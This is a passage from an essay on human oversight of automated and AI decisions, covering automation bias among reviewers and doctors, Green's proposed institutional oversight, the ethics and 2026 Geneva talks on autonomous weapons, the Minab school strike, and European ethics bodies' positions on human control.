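The review found no other study that directly measured this kind of skill loss. Evidence on trainees suggests the opposite effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on quality measures, though it followed only six endoscopists. A system that points out growths might teach beginners what to look for but let experts stop searching for themselves. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, set out to follow doctors with different levels of experience, which tests this better than comparing two three-month periods.

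### Doctors with language models

Large language models offer advice in fluent prose, which may make it harder to resist. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make an answer seem more credible. Readers can easily mistake good writing for evidence that an explanation is sound.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials of doctors working with these models. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors consulted an AI system either before or after forming their own opinion. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses, but the combination did not clearly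 outperform the system alone.

These trials are encouraging for doctors who want help, but they weaken the case that a doctor will reliably improve a model's answer. The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes both effects. GPT-4 is now old, and a doctor has less to add to a stronger model unless the doctor has information the model lacks. In ordinary practice, a doctor may see that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, but a test that gives the doctor and the model the same written facts leaves out that advantage.

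AI agents make review harder because they act on their own conclusions. If an agent misreads a document in its third step, it may base the next twenty steps on the mistake before a person sees any result. A company could use another AI system as the reviewer, but it may also be too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* tested language models that look for security flaws in software and describes them as deferring unevenly to evidence from another program.

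### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rules. He surveyed 41 laws, policies and official guidance documents, mainly about governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of those 7 defined "meaningful" precisely, but they generally expected reviewers to be able to override the system, understand it and avoid relying on it. Green objects that people tend to override systems badly, explanations often increase their trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists even after training.

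Rules that rely on human review make a system look safe even if reviewers can't do what the rules expect. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk tool called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the tool, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the tool is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so.

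Oversight rules also affect who gets the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks that the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who trusted it. The officers were part of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, though they were also at fault.

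He proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be off limits entirely, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the right arrangement would depend on how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much discretion the decision requires:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
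|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is not very trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that wanted people to work with an algorithm would also have to test the two together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. Luca's office could have given officials 100 old files with known outcomes, some of them from honest people who had just moved, and counted how many they suspended. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went into use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology.

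The Polish case supports Green, because courts and auditors achieved what counsellors had not. The Dutch case supports him less, because Amnesty describes years of political and public alarm about benefit fraud before the harsh policies began, so an elected body might well have approved the risk model. Tests on volunteers may also miss problems that appear only when staff are tired and have targets to meet. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring a system after launch, but this helps only if someone acts on the results.

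Green's evidence counts against relying on reviewers as the main safeguard. It doesn't show that removing them would be better, and he doesn't recommend that. A reviewer might miss the refuge's letter in Marta's file, but removing the reviewer would also remove the chance of someone noticing it.

### Training, friction and second readers

Others accept much of this evidence and conclude that institutions should design human review better. The EDPS recommends training that shows reviewers examples of the system's failures, citing research that such exposure can reduce automation bias. Green agrees that training helps somewhat but cites evidence that it doesn't eliminate the problem.

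Explanations have had mixed results. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *AI Consilium* cites another randomised study, in which visual explanations did not undo the damage from biased advice. But *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer much easier than working it out. "High risk of fraud" gives Luca nothing to check, whereas "New address, new bank account, see the letter on page 4" would direct him to the letter about the refuge.

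A more promising method is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's, which makes them rely on the machine less. Green counts this among the promising approaches, and he and Chen included it in their experiments. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave an estimate before they saw the advice, which may be one reason they changed their minds fairly rarely. The method takes longer, however, so it suits a radiologist better than a moderator with seconds to judge each image.

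The Polish software put the extra work in the wrong place, because counsellors had to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing with it. A job centre could instead ask counsellors for a sentence of explanation whenever they put someone in the third profile, though they might paste in the same sentence every time. Requiring reasons for overrides can also be useful if reviewers are biased, as some of the American judges seem to be. An agency therefore needs to know which mistake its staff are making before it decides which choices they must justify.

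A second reader helps most when the two work independently. Suppose each reader misses 30 per cent of a system's errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error only 9 per cent of the time. If the second reader simply trusts the first, both will miss it 30 per cent of the time. For two readers who have seen the same fraud score, the rate will probably fall between 9 and 30 per cent. The EDPS suggests having people assess a case without seeing each other's decisions, but it offers little trial evidence on automated decisions, and this approach doubles the work.

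Reviewers also stop paying attention when a system rarely fails. To prevent this, airport security uses Threat Image Projection, software that occasionally inserts a fake weapon into an X-ray image and then tells the screener whether they caught it. A benefits office could slip in files with known answers, such as an honest claimant with a high score. This would keep officials alert and show managers how many wrong scores officials catch.

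The rate at which reviewers override a system is hard to interpret on its own. An outside audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. They could have been careless, or the system could have been right 95 per cent of the time and the officers caught every error. Setting a target for overrides would not help, because staff could meet it by changing results at random. Auditors need to know whether the changes were right, and whether some groups benefited from them more than others.

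Checking whether reviewers correct the machine requires a correct answer to compare with, which is easier to find in some fields than in others. A later scan may reveal a missed tumour, but nobody can look up whether a hiring decision was fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the company that built a system and the employer using it may disagree about what fairness means. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. An applicant who suspected that a recruiter had merely followed the machine would therefore have to find, and probably pay, an expert.

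## Why is killing treated as a decision that must never be delegated?

A job applicant who pays for an expert and successfully contests a rejection may still get compensation, or even the job, but a person killed in a mistaken attack can't benefit from a right to contest the decision. Floridi's condition for delegating, that people can later take the decision back, also comes too late for that person. This is the simplest reason most defenders of human control agree about lethal force, including many who would let a machine issue bus passes or loans.

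Killing in war also lacks the protections that apply to other grave decisions. A court hears the defence before it sends someone to prison. People under attack get no notice, reasons or hearing, so any care in the decision has to come from the attackers.

Pope Francis told the G7 in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" (Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that a highly autonomous weapon might one day be under meaningful human control, and some roboticists think machines could fight more humanely than soldiers do.

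The dispute is mainly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that once someone activates such a weapon, it relies on its sensors and a stored description of the target. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot picks every target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

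### Can a machine apply the laws of war?

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. It forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage, and it requires feasible precautions to protect civilians. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot apply these rules.

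Machines are often good at classification, but distinction is harder than classifying people by appearance because their legal status depends on more than how they look. A fighter who drops his rifle and surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his sheep from wolves never was one. The enemy also has a motive to fool the classifier, a problem that doesn't arise in tasks such as detecting tumours. If an army learned that a weapon always spared ambulances, it might start moving ammunition in them.

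Proportionality is harder because it compares things that have no common unit. A commander might be able to destroy a fuel depot tonight, probably killing four people in the house next door, or wait until morning, when the house will be empty but half the fuel will be gone. Software could estimate the deaths and the litres, but somebody has to decide how many lives the fuel is worth. A legislature can set one threshold for bail and defend it in public, but a single threshold is harder to set for strikes like this because the value of a fuel depot changes with the course of the battle.

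In the volume edited by Fossa and colleagues, Viola Schiaffonati and Guglielmo Tamburrini stress how hard it is to predict what an autonomous weapon will do in a fast-changing, disorderly battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that this unpredictability makes civilians hard to protect.

The argument is strongest in a crowded town and much weaker on the open sea or against incoming rockets. It also depends on what machines can currently do, so anyone who relies on it alone would have to accept autonomous weapons that passed the test.

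### Who would answer for an unlawful death?

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths, and a similar problem arises in criminal law. A war crime conviction generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind. If a weapon attacks a school that nobody meant it to attack, a prosecutor may have no one to charge.

The gap is narrower than it first appears, because humanitarian law already applies to these weapons and a state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Königs's point about accepted risk also applies. A commander who releases a weapon in a city, knowing that it misidentifies one target in fifty, can hardly claim that such an error was unexpected. But victims' families may want more than money from a state, and a commander who sincerely trusted a well-tested weapon might be neither guilty nor negligent.

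### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called in 2013 for states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. Part of his objection was that an algorithm should not decide whether a person dies. When a weapon selects targets by matching people to a profile, no one considers them as human beings whose lives matter.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. In his view, a killing cannot be lawful without human judgement, much as a punishment cannot be lawful without a trial. A mob that hangs a murderer does wrong even if a court would have passed the same sentence.

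The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that autonomous weapons are not a special threat to dignity. He argued that the attack's effect on the victims is what matters, and that it makes no difference to them whether a person or a program released the bomb. People who live for months in fear of a piloted drone may suffer a worse indignity than those near an autonomous one. Birnbacher also worried that the word "dignity" loses its force when people use it against everything they find repellent.

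Amanda Sharkey, a British roboticist, reached a milder conclusion in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She takes the dignity objection seriously but finds that it applies to other weapons too, and she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone. She thinks problems with humanitarian law and human control give them stronger arguments.

Other weapons pose a difficulty for Heyns and Asaro. A gunner who fires an artillery shell at a map reference twenty kilometres away does not consider the people there as individuals either. A defender of their view could reply that someone still judged an attack on that place, at that time, to be worth the deaths. But this reply supports only a requirement that someone think about each attack, which is weaker than a requirement to recognise each victim as an individual.

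Birnbacher's appeal to the victim's viewpoint is not decisive, though. The widow whose friend sent her a computer-written condolence letter was wronged even if she never found out, and Asaro could say the same of someone killed by a machine. It is harder to say how much that wrong matters. If piloted aircraft killed twice as many villagers as autonomous aircraft did, most villagers would surely want the autonomous ones, and it would be odd to overrule them to protect their dignity.

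### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks robots might behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. It doesn't panic or take revenge. It can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can follow, and could report crimes that soldiers commit in front of it. Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines do behave better than people.

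People do make terrible mistakes under pressure. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

Some of Arkin's advantages don't require autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone, for example, doesn't need to shoot in self-defence. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break its coded rules. An army could give that software the power to stop a human's attack but not to start one.

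A lower error rate may also fail to reduce deaths if it comes with many more attacks. Suppose automation cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong place from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but lets an army attack 5,000 targets instead of 1,000. The number of wrong strikes rises from 20 to 50. The US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 shows how quickly the number of targets can grow. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, with the help of AI-enabled software, and 13,000 by the end of the first month.

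Arkin could answer that more attacks might end a war sooner, but that depends on the war, and this one was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### Three jobs for a person

Daniele Amoroso, an Italian scholar of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, ask what a person has to contribute for control over a weapon to be worth having. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they assign people three roles:

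- **Fail-safe.** The person helps prevent a malfunction or misjudgement from turning into an unlawful attack.
- **Bearer of accountability.** The person is placed so that criminal law can hold them responsible if the attack is a crime.
- **Moral agent.** Someone capable of moral judgement makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The three human roles correspond to the three arguments against autonomous weapons, so someone who rejects the appeal to dignity can still accept that a human should serve as a fail-safe and bear accountability. A fail-safe needs time and information to intervene, while a person who bears accountability might have neither and be blamed for a failure they had little control over, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

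Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think one form of control suits every weapon. They draw on a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the weapon system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks only a target that a person has found | Chooses the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
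| 4 | Selects a target and prepares to attack | Has a limited time to veto |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing |

How much human control a weapon needs depends on its type, its mission and where it operates. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles must fire within seconds and does not aim at people, so a human veto may be enough. The same gun pointed at a harbour full of small boats would need much closer control.

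Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the strictest levels of human control by default. States could allow less control only for exceptions listed in an international agreement. This would stop an army from deciding for itself that its newest weapon is safe enough. But the scheme depends on an agreement that states have found very hard to reach.

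The third level, at which a person must approve every attack, deserves particular suspicion because it is less strict than it sounds. Luca suspended Marta's benefit under the same arrangement. At the second level, a person at least has to compare some targets before choosing one.

### The encyclical on war

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (paragraphs 197 to 200) says that armies may not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines, and that the use of force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". It gives three criteria for the military use of AI: responsibility, time for judgement and the protection of civilians.

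The first criterion requires armies to define who is responsible at every stage, from designing a system to relying on it for a particular decision. That would help prevent the misunderstanding between programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. The second rules out approvals given too quickly for anyone to think about the decision. The third means that a system cannot be judged only by its speed and the military advantage it brings.

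According to Human Rights Watch, Popes Francis and Leo have both argued that leaving lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity and insulates political and military leaders from the moral weight of their actions. Birnbacher's objection doesn't apply to the second argument, which is about the people who order the killing and what they may become willing to order.

Leo XIV applied the same standard to decisions about freedom in his 30 October 2026 speech rejecting legal personality for machines. He warned that putting someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database can reduce them to a piece of data.

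The encyclical still says there is value in building sound judgement into machines. This is consistent with its ban, because a targeting system that recognises a playground is safer than one that doesn't, even when a person makes the decision. The ban is also compatible with Arkin's ethical governor, as long as the governor can only block an attack.

### From a campaign phrase to the Geneva talks

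Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, the year Human Rights Watch and others founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The phrase let diplomats discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous. It also let them agree on wording while meaning different things, since a general who approves a type of weapon and an officer who approves each shot can both claim to exercise such control. American policy has instead used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commits the armed forces to less.

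Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

Before meeting in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*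 (2026).

After negotiating through the night, the states reached a compromise on 21 November. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

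Support for a treaty is wider than the outcome suggests. The ICRC noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument, in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October. The states could negotiate in another forum where no single government has a veto, but a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons.

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Even that treaty would not cover a weapon whose target a person has approved on a machine's recommendation.

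### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. People reviewed the target and ordered the attack, and no autonomous weapon was involved.

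The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the database used for choosing targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others looked at the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

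Early in 2026 the site went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps officers plan attacks. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout.

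How much AI contributed to the strike is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told reporters that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blame the people who compiled the target list. They say AI might have prevented the strike, because even an internet search would have turned up the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

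These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. People made the original mistake years before Maven handled the file. It is still uncertain whether the software made them less likely to catch it, and the published evidence that it did comes from anonymous officials.

The reviewers lacked information as well as time. They had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. If ten teams had worked twelve hours a day for three days, each target would have received about 22 minutes. Luca had about as long in the redesigned fraud office, but Marta's file contained the letter from her refuge. At Minab, the analyst's remark was recorded elsewhere, and Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones had little reason to doubt the label.

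A long chain of approvals can amount to a single check when every reviewer starts from the same record. Here, some of the staff apparently also expected Maven to run a check that its maker says it never promised. In terms of tracking and tracing, the process responded to an old label instead of to the children in the building, and it isn't clear that anyone understood what the system would miss.

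Someone whose job was to look for reasons against the attack might have done better. The Pentagon had teams that mapped civilian life around a target and suggested less dangerous ways to strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any of the teams reviewed the site. Officials could not say whether a review would have been enough. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the function had already caught some. This use of machine judgement is close to what the encyclical allows.

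The law does not excuse an attacker for having followed every step. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* also found that the United States had failed to take feasible precautions. A senior administration official answered that the United States does not target civilians, and President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to establish what happened.

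This is a problem for the argument from accountability, which assumes that a human decision leaves someone to answer for it. People took part at every stage, yet the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September. When so many people approve a target, each can shift responsibility to the person before them. A named officer who had to state why the building was a military target, and when someone had last checked, would be harder to excuse, though 1,000 targets a day would require many such officers.

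Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the decision afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine makes it. That check was slow after the Minab strike. Cohen (2026) reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official said a separate inquiry was meant to replace it. That inquiry's findings were still unpublished in late November. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from the service members involved, while other commanders went on choosing targets in Iran.

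## How have European ethics bodies framed the demand for human control?

The governments that met in Geneva have not yet agreed whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding. European ethics bodies set out their demands for human control over civilian decisions in non-binding texts, six of which appeared between 2017 and 2023.

*Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* (*How can humans keep the upper hand?*; Demiaux and Si Abdallah, 2017) summed up a public debate run by France's data protection authority, the CNIL. In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) drew on that statement and five others. In December 2018, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation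 separate from the EU, adopted the *European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in the judicial systems* from its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ). The European Commission's ethics guidelines followed in 2019, and the German Ethics Council's *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and machine") in 2023.

They all want people to stay in control, but for different reasons:

| Text | What control means | Main reason | Ruled out absolutely |
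|---|---|---|---|
| Demiaux and Si Abdallah | People keep questioning a system's settings and effects | Responsibility | Nothing new; French law already reserves diagnosis and court judgments |
| EGE | People choose whether, when and how to delegate, and can intervene | Dignity | Managing people as if they were objects |
| Floridi and colleagues | People decide which decisions to make themselves, and can take the others back | Autonomy | Nothing; they want a public process to draw up a list |
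| CEPEJ | Judges can depart from a system's result; litigants know their options | A fair trial | Nothing, though it has extreme reservations about profiling in criminal cases |
| European Commission guidelines | People are in the loop, on the loop or in command | Trust | Nothing |
| German Ethics Council | People remain the authors of what they do | Human authorship | Replacing people, as a general principle |

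### The person whom the decision affects

In philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to set one's own rules and goals and live by them. Because no machine has this capacity, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) puts "autonomous" in inverted commas when it writes about machines, and denies them the moral standing of a person. It argues that human dignity requires meaningful human intervention to be possible in matters that concern people, and that it would be wrong to decide about people as one decides about objects, "even if this is technically conceivable".

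To show that machines may not decide about people because they lack autonomy, the EGE would need a further premise, such as Susienka's claim that people owe each other recognition. A thermometer also lacks autonomy, but nobody's dignity suffers when a nurse relies on one. The EGE's demand is also weaker than it sounds, because it only requires that human intervention be *possible*. A bank that refused Anna a loan automatically could meet it by letting her phone a loan officer afterwards.

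The EGE is more precise about social scoring, in which an authority grades citizens on their behaviour. It compares this to a caste system, because scoring constructs "different kinds of people" where there are only "different properties" of people. Anna's missed repayments are one of her properties, and a lender has some reason to consider them. If her landlord, her employer and her children's school all used the bank's score too, she would be treated as a low-grade person in general. Anna would need a rule against using the score outside the bank, because having a human approve each refusal would not solve this problem.

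The EGE also wants Europe to consider a new right to meaningful human contact and a new right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". The right to human contact goes beyond decisions, because it could help an old man whose care home had replaced its staff with robots, even if the robots never decided anything about him.

In a note on its charter, CEPEJ (2018) proposes to protect litigants mainly by informing them. People who use an AI tool in a dispute should be told whether its answer is binding and that they have a right to go to court. Italy's National Bioethics Committee showed similar concern for patients in a 2020 joint opinion on AI in medicine, which holds that AI should support doctors and not replace them.

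### The person who decides

Under French law, only a doctor may make a diagnosis and only a judge may give judgment. Demiaux and Si Abdallah doubt that this is enough. If a system became better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, a doctor who disagreed with it would be taking a serious risk. The machine would then be deciding in practice, even though the law still treated the doctor as the one who decides. They also suspect that people might welcome this, because it is tiring to judge others and answer for those judgments.

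They raise the same concern about killing in war, and ask whether the trauma that people can suffer from killing is a necessary safeguard. Danaher, who welcomes some responsibility gaps, would count relief from guilt as a benefit. Each view could be right about different decisions, because a doctor short of ventilators has to refuse somebody, whereas a soldier can often decide not to shoot.

CEPEJ wants to protect judges' independence. The Council of Europe describes CEPEJ's principle of "user control" as "precluding a prescriptive approach", so a system may inform judges but not tell them what to decide. *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica* (Ragone, 2026) states that judges must be able to check the data and processes behind a result at any time, and to depart from it.

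A judge's freedom to decide differently from other courts can conflict with the interests of the people in court. At one of the French debates, speakers hoped that software would show judges how other courts decide, so that the outcome of a case would no longer depend on whether it was heard in Lille or Marseille. Demiaux and Si Abdallah reply that some regional differences may come from judges sensibly adapting to local conditions. But the American sentencing studies that Huq cites show that differences between judges can harm a defendant who gets a harsh one. The freedom to depart from the usual sentence helps defendants only when the judge has a good reason to use it, and CEPEJ's principle doesn't require judges to have one.

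### Deciding who decides

Floridi and colleagues argue that people should keep control over which decisions they delegate to machines. They compared six sets of ethical principles, containing 47 principles in total, and found that most of them fitted the four principles of medical ethics, which are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

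In medicine, autonomy means that patients decide about their own treatment. People who use AI willingly hand some decisions over to it, so Floridi and colleagues redefine autonomy as the power to decide which decisions to make. They call this "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model, and include Floridi's condition that people can always take back a decision they have delegated.

Floridi and colleagues give the example of a pilot who can switch off the autopilot, an option the passengers don't have. Similarly, when a bank automates its lending, its board can switch the system off but loan applicants can't. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that the power to delegate is unequally distributed across society, but their model includes no way to distribute it more widely.

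Taking a decision back from a machine may also be difficult. Suppose the bank dismisses its forty loan officers after automating. Three years later the board loses confidence in the lending model, but nobody at the bank can still assess a florist's accounts. The board could reverse its decision in principle, which is all Floridi's condition requires, but it would need a year to hire and train people. Floridi and colleagues warn that lost skills in diagnosis and aviation could be dangerous if AI failed. A stricter version of their condition would require an institution to keep enough trained people to take over.

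The paper also counts underusing AI as a harm, since fear or clumsy regulation could deprive people of its benefits. The point is sound, as Flint's abandoned pipe-finding tool shows, although the committee behind the paper included people from IBM, the internet company Naver and the trade association Digital Europe, who had an obvious interest in making it.

The German Ethics Council asks whether each act of delegation widens or narrows human authorship, meaning people's ability to act for their own reasons and answer for what they do. It applies this question to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. In its view, machines do not act in this sense, so they cannot take over responsibility.

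Delegation can increase one person's authorship while reducing another's. In the benefits office, software that sorted routine claims could free Luca to investigate the difficult ones. If the same software suspended Marta's payments, she would have less control over her life. The German question is therefore more useful than Floridi's model for identifying who loses when an institution delegates. But answering it doesn't settle how much of Marta's loss Luca's gain could justify.

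### Choices that belong to everyone

Reviewing automated decisions one by one cannot fix every problem they raise. French school-leavers used to apply to university through software called Admission Post-Bac, which drew lots for places on some oversubscribed courses. When this became known, the public blamed the algorithm. Demiaux and Si Abdallah point out that the lottery was a political choice, and that the government could have selected applicants on merit or paid for more places. Having an official confirm each result would not have changed that choice.

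Encouragingly, when the state published the source code, it included the programmers' record of which instruction from the administration lay behind each change. Citizens could therefore trace the rule to the people who had ordered it, which is roughly what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask for.

A harmless rule can also become a public matter when many people use it. Demiaux and Si Abdallah borrow an example from the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who imagined writing down the rules she uses to plan her children's meals. A program that followed those rules would affect only her family, but if millions of families used it, some foods could become expensive and the producers of others could go bankrupt. There would be no individual refusal for anyone to appeal.

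Demiaux and Si Abdallah suggest rethinking the legal duty to involve a person, because if a company automates a task to save time, an effective human check on every decision may remove the benefit. They propose that people could instead periodically examine and debate whole series of decisions, along with the system's settings and its direct and indirect effects. Green's institutional oversight, proposed four years later, rests on a similar idea.

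Reviewing many files together can reveal a pattern that no single file shows, such as the bank's failure to include a field for illness, but the review may come after Anna has lost the van. Demiaux and Si Abdallah accept that in sensitive areas such as health, the stakes may justify involving a person in each decision.

In 1981 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, rejected GAMIN, a health ministry project to identify children at psychological or social risk, even though the ministry had promised effective human intervention. By 2004, French law allowed automated credit decisions if refused customers could ask a person to review them. Demiaux and Si Abdallah wonder whether the CNIL would still reject GAMIN today, since people have grown used to algorithms. Replacing human checks on individual decisions with occasional reviews could be a sensible reform, but it could also further loosen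 the demand for human control.

Members of the public seemed to want more control. The CNIL brought together 37 volunteers in Montpellier for a Saturday discussion of algorithms, and 95 per cent of them, about 35 people, wanted humans to keep control of how algorithms develop. The group was small and self-selected, so the result is weak evidence of opinion in France as a whole.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies wants democratic debate to settle the main decisions about regulating AI, and Floridi and colleagues want the public to help decide which tasks nobody should delegate to it. These proposals would give people a say as citizens, although a majority could still vote for a system that treated a minority badly.

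### The red lines that disappeared

The European Commission's guidelines caused the sharpest dispute. In June 2018, the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Smuha coordinated the group, which had 52 members, many of them from industry.

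The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the few ethicists involved, called the process "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, as the guidelines came out. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, had spent months drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their examples included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

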